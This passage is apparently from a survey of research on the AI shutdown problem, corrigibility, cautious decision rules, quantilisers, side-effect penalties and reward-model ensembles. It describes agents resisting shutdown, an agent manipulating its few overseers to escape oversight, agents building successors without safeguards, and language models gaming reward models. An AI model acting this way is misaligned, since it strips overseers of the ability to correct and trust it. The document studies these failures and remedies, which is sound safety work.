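The result depends on the agent's patience. If it discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, waiting 1,000 years would leave only about 0.004 per cent of the value, and waiting even one year would be worthwhile only if there were more than a 1 per cent chance of doubling the value. A patient agent would be careful while it learned, but it would still prefer to be running when it got the answer.

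Shah's reply also shows that resisting shutdown isn't always bad for people. In the paperclip table, if the agent's candidates include the truth and the agent can learn which one is right, people get 100 when it stays on and 30 when they shut it down.

### How much error the scheme can absorb

Shah treats assistance games as a description of what we want from an AI system, not as instructions for building one, and grants that they may have a narrow safety margin. A slightly wrong model of how people behave could produce a slightly wrong reward function, and maximising it might still be catastrophic. But Shah doubts that such a bad error is that easy to make, because people give plenty of evidence that they don't want to be murdered. An agent that learned only from people's actions would be at greater risk, since what someone does today is little evidence of how she ranks distant futures.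 Shah expects a realistic agent to learn from what people say as well.

Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley with Russell as an adviser, is more worried about the margin for error. Chan expects that an agent with almost any prior and updating rule we know how to write down would quickly stop accepting shutdown. Like Carey, Chan points out that the scheme fails when the prior or the model of the person is wrong, which is also when people most need to shut the agent down. Chan would prefer a method that still works when designers have made fairly large mistakes in specifying the agent.

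A numerical example shows how strongly deference depends on the agent's prior. Suppose an agent believes that staying on, learning and then acting has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 100 to people and a 1 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth −5,000. The average is 49, which is better than the value of 30 that people would achieve alone. Now they order it to shut down. The agent believes they would certainly give this order if a disaster were coming, and would give it by mistake 5 per cent of the time otherwise. After the order, it puts the chance of disaster at about 17 per cent and the value of staying on at about −760, so it shuts down.

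If the agent's prior had excluded the disaster, it would have had to treat the order as a mistake. It would still have expected 100 from staying on, however often people repeated the order.

### Where Russell and Yudkowsky disagree

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the post's example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. Once they tell it "red", it has learned everything it wanted from them, and shutting down would only prevent the red paperclips.

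Russell objects that this AI is certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He also points out that staying on to observe people is itself an action. The agent might be blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, so it should propose to keep observing and let people decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem.

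Yudkowsky replies that an agent will stop exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain, and that it will protect itself beforehand because it can foresee that point. He worries that any learning rule researchers can now state would leave the agent with an average objective far from human values, and that maximising this objective would destroy everything people care about.

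According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Russell depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's holds if it couldn't.

The earlier examples of misspecification show that an agent can become confident in a false explanation and that more data may not help. They don't show that every available prior leads to disaster, and Yudkowsky doesn't prove this in the exchange. Russell argues that a small error would be tolerable. If the agent's prior excluded the true reward function but included one whose pursuit gave people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would still do far better than by their own efforts. This is true by definition, because Russell measures the error by its outcome. But a reward function can look close to the true one and still have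 very different results under strong optimisation, as when Alice's assistant pursued luxury and ignored quiet.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it helps for an agent to learn preferences instead of people writing them down. Russell compares building an agent that learns to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress towards an AI that people could trust to act alone, but he doesn't think it is progress towards one they could correct. He argues that an agent wouldn't let people edit its learning rule, whether the rule was perfect or was missing a line that they wanted to put back.

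It is also unclear how to build this kind of uncertainty into systems trained by deep learning. Shah points out that training finds a program that performs well on the training examples, and many programs that do so wouldn't reason about people's preferences as an assistance game requires. In response to a similar objection, Russell says that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that designers can program more directly.

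Even an agent that has learned all it can about preferences may benefit from a veto, for instance if it misread the dates on a booking page. *The Veto Variable* therefore counts a goal as settled only if the agent sees no value in being corrected by a veto, either about the goal or about how to achieve it.

Oversight is only a risk to an agent with a settled goal. If the goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to kill people to remove that risk, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few who can overrule it. Suppose ten overseers control a system that serves 10 million people, and the agent weighs everyone's welfare equally. Ruining the lives of all ten would reduce total welfare by only a millionth. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the agent would accept that loss for any larger gain from escaping oversight.

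### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Some proposals would make the agent defer regardless of its estimate of people's preferences. In the 2025 paper that describes the retailer and the defective product, Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking an order to shut down above every other consideration.

Each option can be described by whether the agent shuts down and how well it does its task. If preferences about either don't depend on the other, the option's value is the sum of a shutdown value and a task value. The shutdown value must depend on what the person has ordered, so the agent gets a bonus γ for shutting down if she told it to, and the same bonus for staying on if she didn't.

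The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose the bonus, γ, is 100 and Alice's assistant can gain up to 10 on each booking by ignoring her order. With three bookings left, it can gain at most 30, so it obeys. With 11 left, it can gain up to 110, so it may disobey. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so the agent can no longer tell a good booking from a better one.

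The researchers solve this with lexicographic utility, in which the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If each option is a pair of numbers, with 1 for obeying or 0 for disobeying followed by the task value, then (1, 0) is better than (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 8) is better than (1, 5). They suggest building this priority into the agent and having it learn only the task values from data. If it learned both from examples that didn't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, it would learn to prefer whichever was more common in the data, shutting down or staying on.

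Absolute priorities can have absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. If "do not kill" came first, a robot could never drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to handle because the order is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, just as a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. The problem could return if the agent can affect the chance that an order reaches it. An assistant that put obeying shutdown orders first would then delay every booking to make Alice's phone line slightly more reliable.

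Their model also takes the order as given. The agent gets the maximum score for obedience whether or not Alice orders a shutdown, so the first level of the ranking gives it no reason to leave her free to choose. If it can do more for her while running, the second level gives it a reason to keep her from giving the order. The researchers leave the effects of time to later work, including the possibility that an agent would accept a loss now to control the shutdown button in the future.

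### Ranking several safety objectives

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent separate objectives for several of these problems. From the largest weight to the smallest, they are:

1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding effects that it can't reverse
5. doing the task

The agent multiplies its score on each objective by a weight and adds up the results. These weights are finite, but Nayebi also limits the task score to the range from −*B* to *B*, so task gains can't outgrow them in a single decision. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights, one of the conditions is

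α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅

For example, if *B* is 10 and the last three weights are 42, 41 and 1, the weight on waiting must exceed 72.5. The agent scores +1 if it waits and −1 if it acts without permission, so waiting gains it more than 145. Acting could gain it at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on avoiding irreversible effects and 20 on the task, a total of 145.

The agent therefore waits even for a person who makes mistakes or lacks information, however much it has learned about her. In the file-deletion example, it would always ask before running the code, even if it couldn't tell her which type of code it had and would do better on average by sometimes bypassing her. It would also offer the off switch to the toddler in the self-driving car.

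Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the corrigibility conditions for a single decision and still leave people worse off on average, or violate those conditions and still benefit people. Nayebi's guarantee that people don't lose on average assumes that an overseer stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down at once would not be harmful on average.

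In practice, developers would have to learn some of these scores from data. For a single decision, the probability of a safety failure is then at most a constant times the error in learning and planning, and the constant falls as the gaps between the weights widen. But this bound uses the largest learning error across all possible situations, which is much harder to check than the average error on a test. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it.

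### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference for running longer. They would have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the complete course of events from the agent's start to its shutdown. Such an agent could prefer five paperclips to four if it would shut down at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, whatever happened in either.

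This differs from ordinary indifference. If Alice were indifferent between two hotels, a small discount on one would make her prefer it. Thornley's agent has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, even when one becomes slightly better, and it chooses between them at random.

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that competent agents won't face this choice, because each of their options leaves some chance of every possible length of time before shutdown. An agent that assigned zero probability to one of these lengths could never revise that estimate, whatever evidence it saw.

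The next step assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to make one option more likely than another when it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice-cream shop gives you a free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make one of them more likely. Thornley proves that an agent which follows this principle, and has preferences only between options with the same possible lengths, will never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

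Thornley illustrates the effect of neutrality with a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown would use up one paperclip but make it likely that the agent runs for two steps instead of one.

| Agent's choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
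| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both cases.

This agent doesn't care what people want, and it learns nothing from their order to shut down. Its willingness to comply therefore can't decrease as it learns, and a wrong estimate of human preferences doesn't remove it. This is closer to what Chan asked for, provided the training works.

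The guarantee covers only cases in which the agent must give something up to resist shutdown. A neutral agent could still take a step that helped it however long it ran before shutdown and also made shutdown harder, such as moving to a faster computer that people found harder to reach. But it would not give up anything to hide the move if hiding it only delayed shutdown.

Critics have also argued that agents with incomplete preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A⁻, but has no preference between A and B or between A⁻ and B. It might trade A for B and then B for A⁻. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* reports that John Wentworth and David Lorell raised an objection of this kind to Thornley's approach, and presents theorems to show that such agents can avoid such losses. In this example, the agent only has to remember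 that it gave up A and refuse the second trade.

### Whether the danger justifies the remedies

These proposals would be less urgent if advanced agents were likely to shut down when it mattered. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that researchers haven't adequately supported the claim that these agents won't shut down. For Thorstad, the relevant danger is an agent that refuses to stop, or prevents people from asking it to stop, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

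Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that an existential catastrophe would defeat many of them. We would have to know the agent's goals and how it weighs them to predict whether it would resist being switched off.

Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the best behaviour in training. If so, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino one. Thorstad points out that current AI systems generalise much better than that, and considers the experiments in which language models resisted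 shutdown too limited to establish the larger claim.

According to an earlier theorem of Thornley's, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until people ask it to shut down. Their request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, which gives the agent a reason to comply, and it has a further reason if it cares about their wishes.

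Defenders can answer that the warning works only if the agent's prior allows for the danger, as in the earlier shutdown example. Thorstad recognises that an agent might be badly confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them, but wants an argument that this is likely. Shah's point about murder supports Thorstad, since an agent would have to miss an enormous amount of evidence to think that people wanted a catastrophe. An agent that understood people's wishes but didn't share them would be a different problem, which more evidence about those wishes wouldn't solve.

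Thorstad also objects that remedies such as Thornley's impose a safety tax, meaning they make agents less useful. Suppose an agent can press a button to choose between a short game, in which it collects one coin, and a longer game, in which it collects two. An ordinary agent chooses the longer game. An agent trained to have no preference between lengths chooses each game half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the trained agent would average 50.5, and the loss would grow without limit as the longer game offered more.

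Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that this reasoning fails only if the person would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. The neutral agent has no such preference between lengths, so it isn't acting against its own preferences. This defends the agent's rationality, but the person who wanted more coins still loses them.

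Thornley can also reply that deployed agents won't choose the length of their run at random, since all their options leave some chance of every length. They still won't give anything up for a longer run, however useful it would be. For example, if a robot's run ended when its battery died, a neutral robot wouldn't interrupt its work to recharge just to make the run longer. Its owners would have to charge it themselves or give it some other reason to recharge.

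Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have tested a training method for this proposal on small language models. The models could give up points to make it more likely that they would be shut down later rather than sooner. Training lowered the average probability that they would do this from 62 to 30 per cent in one model and from 42 to 23 per cent in another. The trained models also did their tasks almost perfectly, compared with the best possible result for the length of run each had chosen. The researchers acknowledge that this measure leaves out the loss Thorstad describes.

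Whether a safety tax is worth paying depends on the size of the danger. Suppose the remedy uses up a share *t* of the value an agent produces, and that without it there is a probability *p* that the agent will resist a shutdown that would have prevented a loss *L* times that value. If the remedy always works, it is worthwhile when

*p* · *L* > *t*

If *t* is 5 per cent and *L* is 1,000, *p* only has to exceed 0.005 per cent, or 0.01 per cent if the remedy works half the time. Defenders can therefore justify a substantial tax without showing that resistance is likely, as long as the possible loss is large enough. But they still need some evidence about *p*, and Thorstad objects that the existing arguments provide very little.

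## Cautious decision rules and what they give up

An agent that obeys every order to stop must still decide what to do when nobody is there to give one. Suppose Alice is on a long flight and a resort's sale ends before she lands. Her assistant can pay for a non-refundable week (the bold option), pay for one night (the modest option), or do nothing. It considers three reward functions equally likely.

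| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 12 | −9 | 5 | −9 | 9 |
| Modest | 4 | 4 | −1 | 2.3 | −1 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

An action's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available action under the same reward function. If R₁ is true, the modest booking is worth 4 and the bold one is worth 12, so the modest booking's regret is 8.

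Writing R_θ(*a*) for the value of action *a* under candidate θ, an agent could follow any of these rules:

- best average: maximise Σ P(θ) · R_θ(*a*), which picks bold
- smallest worst-case regret: minimise max_θ [max_b R_θ(*b*) − R_θ(*a*)], which picks modest
- best worst case: maximise min_θ R_θ(*a*), which picks nothing

Only the averaging rule uses the probabilities, so the other two rules protect Alice if the assistant has the right candidates but the wrong probabilities. If R₃ were really 60 per cent likely, the bold booking would lose 0.6 on average and the modest one would gain 1. But the cautious rules also ignore the probabilities when they are right. If R₃ had a probability of one in a million, the worst-case rule would still have the assistant book nothing and give up almost 12.

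Adding a candidate can lower an action's worst case but never raise it. If the set is broad enough, an agent that can always do nothing at a value of 0 will do nothing forever, because every other action is terrible under some candidate. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

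Doing nothing looks safe in the table only because its value is 0 under every candidate. Suppose the assistant adds a fourth candidate, under which Alice badly needs somewhere to stay, so that the bold option is worth 5, the modest booking −2 and doing nothing −20. The worst-case rule now picks the modest booking. So the rule favours inaction only when the candidates leave out the harm that inaction can do.

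Regret counts missed opportunities, which makes paralysis less likely, but it depends on which other options are available. Suppose the assistant could also buy a timeshare worth 20 under R₁ and −100 under R₂ and R₃. The assistant would never buy the timeshare, since the regret could reach 112. But adding this option raises the modest booking's largest regret from 8 to 16 and leaves the bold booking's at 9, so the assistant switches to the bold booking.

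Developers can also use regret in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers systems that learn a goal which matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. An adversary that picks the training situations where the system has the most regret will pick those in which the two goals conflict. The paper proves that a system trained to minimise this regret won't pursue the wrong goal in any mix of the situations the designers specified. The proof doesn't cover situations they left out.

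### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it.

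They propose that the robot treat her function as evidence of what she wants in the environment she designed it for. Suppose a reward function is a list of weights *w* on features such as dirt and grass. Let *w̃* be the weights she wrote, and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that a robot following *w̃* would meet in training. Then

P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(*k* · *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*)

The number *k* measures how good the robot thinks she is at writing reward functions. Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by rating all behaviour highly. There was no lava in training, so the weight on lava changes neither φ̃ nor Z, and the robot's belief about that weight stays as wide as its prior.

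Suppose the prior allows any weight on lava from −10 to 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross the lava to save a single step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … from the posterior and choose the route that maximises

Σₜ minᵢ *w*ᵢ·φ(*s*ₜ)

The robot picks the worst sampled weights separately at each step of the route. This worked better than picking them once for the whole route, probably because a small sample may not include a single set of weights that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

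They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The robot largely avoided the lava, even in a harder version where it had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers. It did worse when the engineer's reward function was based on a classifier's labels of dirt, grass and target. The behaviour that the robot learned from then depended on the 50 numbers in a more complicated way, so it was harder to infer both her weights and how uncertain to be about them.

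This protects against a reward function that works where the designer tested it but gives arbitrary scores to things she never considered. It doesn't correct systematic mistakes she made about the terrain she did consider. It also works only if the true reward function is close to one of the candidates. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour, probably no set of weights on red, green and blue would capture what she wants.

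The robot also avoids good surprises. It would steer around a pot of gold as it does around lava, because both are new and some plausible weights make each bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer about such cases to be important.

Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidates. In the resort table, adding 10 to every value under R₃ doesn't change what Alice would prefer if R₃ were true. But it changes the worst cases to 1 for bold, 4 for modest and 0 for nothing, so the assistant switches from nothing to the modest booking. Averages and regrets don't have this problem, because the differences between actions stay the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points. Setting the starting position to 0 makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the average of the training features to 0 worked best, which they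 attribute to the training and test maps being similar.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter limit the paralysis by ignoring the least probable hypotheses and letting the agent ask for help. Their agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and what rewards it will receive. For Alice's assistant, a world-model might predict how she will rate each booking. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95, and calls this set M_β. It then follows the policy π that achieves

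max_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the expected reward of π if world-model ν is true.

A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, can choose the action in the agent's place. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. It asks the mentor to act if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

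Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Take the true world-model μ and change one thing, so that all rewards are 0 forever once E occurs. This altered copy predicts exactly the same as the truth until E occurs, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the truth. As long as the copy stays in M_β, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or asks. If *w* is the prior probability of the true model and *c* is the copy's prior probability divided by *w*, then

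P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* · *w*)

If *w* is 1 per cent and *c* is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. The agent then has to plan for the worst case across almost everything it considers possible. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent acts alone.

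This works as long as the mentor wouldn't cause the disaster. Nobody has to describe it, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it in the agent's plans, whereas a person with a veto has to notice what is wrong with each proposal.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result with a simpler agent. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or less.

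If the agent gives probability *p* to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) · *p*

so the mentor takes over once *p* reaches 2/(L + 1). When L is 999, this is 0.2 per cent. A larger L therefore makes the agent more cautious.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to trigger E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a disaster doubles the L required to guarantee protection from it, so 20 extra bits make the required L about a million times as large.

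To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands over control at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, which is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks towards zero.

Nobody can run either agent as defined. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs too much computation, and no computer can exactly calculate the choices of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent. Both proofs also assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and that the mentors stay safe, even in situations that the agent has already changed. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

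Like the lava-avoiding robot, these agents can't tell good novelty from bad. They can still improve on a mentor in familiar ways. If a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, Cohen and Hutter's agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But if a valuable result requires something no mentor could achieve, the agent's caution may prevent it from achieving that result too.

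These rules also don't prevent a mistake that has been made before. Suppose the mentor has always booked luxury hotels for Alice, and the reward signal wrongly counts these bookings as successes. Another luxury hotel follows precedent, so the agent books it without hesitation.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes this method as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising.

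A quantiliser with a *q* of 0.1 is at most ten times as likely as the baseline to take any particular action, because it concentrates all its choices on a tenth of the probability. If no action has a negative cost, then

E[cost under the quantiliser] ≤ (1/*q*) · E[cost under the baseline]

This holds even if the estimate gives the worst actions the highest scores. Suppose the scores of a travel agent's ordinary bookings follow a standard normal distribution. The scores are all correct, except that the top-scoring booking in every 10,000 is worth 100 less to Alice than its score.

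| Assistant picks at random from | Average score | Average hidden loss | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| all bookings | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| the top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| the top 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| the top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |
| the top 0.01% | 3.96 | 100 | −96.04 |

The score rises slowly from row to row while the hidden loss grows tenfold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilisers for this pattern, in which results appear to improve as someone lowers *q* until they fail, possibly suddenly. In this example, the right *q* depends on how common and how bad the hidden losses are, which the designer doesn't know.

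The bound also depends on the baseline being safe. If the people whose behaviour supplies the baseline make a serious mistake in one booking out of 20, a quantiliser with a *q* of 0.1 may make that mistake up to half the time. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy baseline would come from.

*When to use quantilization* works out which kinds of hidden value favour the method:

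- **Hidden effects can be very bad but not good.** Quantilising gives the best guarantee for a given limit on how far the agent may depart from the baseline.
- **Hidden losses are limited, but hidden gains are not.** An agent might as well maximise its estimate or imitate the baseline, depending on the numbers.
- **Hidden effects can be very bad or very good.** Only imitation gives any guarantee.

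The last case is a problem because large effects can cancel out and leave a harmless average. If half of all ordinary actions have a hidden value of 1,000 and half have −1,000, the baseline averages 0, but a quantiliser with a *q* of 0.5 could choose only from the bad half. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where people put everything important into either the stated goal or the demonstrations, and where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

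Repeated choices can weaken the bound. If each choice does its own separate harm, the total is still at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. But if a disaster requires an unusual choice at ten steps in a row, a quantiliser with a *q* of 0.1 could be up to ten billion times as likely as the baseline to cause it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm.

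A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that the quantiliser will probably avoid this if building one would be bizarre under the baseline. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantiliser still has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can instead subtract a penalty for changing things that the task doesn't require the agent to change. In 2020, Turner and others proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. As Overman and Bayati (2026) explain in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the designer supplies a set of extra goals. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *a*₀ be a baseline action such as doing nothing. Leaving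 out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The extra goals don't have to include what the person wants. The method assumes that an action that substantially changes the agent's ability to pursue many goals probably also greatly affects the true goal. Relative reachability, a related method, penalises actions that make it harder to reach other states.

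Suppose a non-refundable room has an estimated value of 10 to Alice and changes the attainable values by 5 in total, because it uses up her travel budget. A refundable room has an estimated value of 8 and changes them by 1. If λ is below 0.5, the assistant books the non-refundable room. If λ is between 0.5 and 8, it books the refundable one, and above 8 it does nothing.

The penalty can limit the damage from a reward function that overrates an action with wide effects. But it misses harm that doesn't affect the extra goals. A refundable room above a nightclub could ruin Alice's sleep before an important meeting without changing what the assistant could do next. The penalty also counts improvements as changes, so it discourages an agent from doing a great deal of good.

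Overman and Bayati let λ adjust itself. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise actions that the overseers score very differently from the baseline action. After each step, λ changes according to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm just observed on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the harm rate the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after harm and less cautious after safe steps.

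Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm doesn't exceed the target α, even in adversarial situations. In a modified set of software tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and the harm rate closely matched the target. But the rule adjusts after harm happens, so it limits how often harm occurs and can't guarantee that it will prevent the first disaster. The proof also assumes that the baseline action is safe enough once λ is large.

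Designers disagree about what to compare an action with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that comparing the world with its starting state can penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalised repeatedly for one action and is never penalised for doing nothing.

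That makes inaction look harmless even when it isn't. If a car's driving system stops steering on a motorway, it incurs no penalty at that step, but the passengers may die. Stopping would be penalised if the baseline were a world without the system, because a person would then be steering. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this kind of baseline. It counts an agent as harmful if its results are worse than if nobody had deployed it, as when a robot breaks a vase, and as catastrophic only if they are far worse.

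Marklund and colleagues measure how bad a result is by comparing it with a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want, as if an agent had undone everything people had built. They argue that the worst possible outcome is a poor reference point because only a malicious agent would aim for it, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does damage while pursuing something else.

Penalties for harm also reduce help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive requests for favours, some of which would damage an absent team's work. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of these trap favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. However, the share of all favours that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the requesting teams' success rate fell by the same 7 points. Automatic reports of errors that the agents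 had caused for others appeared instead to help the agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers who train language models on a learned reward can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They then have to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common methods are special cases or approximations of

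*r̃* = −τ · log E[e^(−*r*/τ)]

The average is over the models' scores *r*, and τ controls how cautious the rule is. When τ is very large, the formula gives the mean score, and as τ approaches 0, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives μ − σ²/(2τ), so developers can subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 10 and the other two give it 0. All ten give a second response 5.

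| Rule, with τ = 1 where needed | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 8 | 5 |
| Full formula | 1.6 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.9 | 5 |

The disputed response ranks higher only under the mean. The variance rule puts it below even the lowest score any model gave it, because the rule treats the split scores as if they were normally distributed. Using the lowest score discards the other nine models' scores. Hahami and colleagues think this explains an earlier report that the lowest score can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

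Ensembles protect against errors that the models don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the average error of J models as

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between errors. Five models with independent errors reduce the variance to 20 per cent of σ². If ρ is 0.5, five models reduce it only to 60 per cent, and no number of models can bring it below 50. In one of their tests, four real models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

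They also tested every combination of five models on school mathematics problems, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers. On average, the full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores did clearly better than the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers was small and got only 3 per cent of them right, so a stronger one might give different results.

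*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors if their members are unbiased, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base often share errors. Models from different developers can share weaknesses too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against the average judgement of four models from different families. The rewards became smoother, but the language model still found ways to score highly with the whole group without doing the task properly.

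More caution in one stage of training may do harm in a later one. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) kept a language model close to its original behaviour with three degrees of strictness, then trained it further against three reward models. Their measure of how far the learned reward outran correct answers rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the strictness increased. The evidence is weak because they tried only three settings and the gap was negative for most of the later training.

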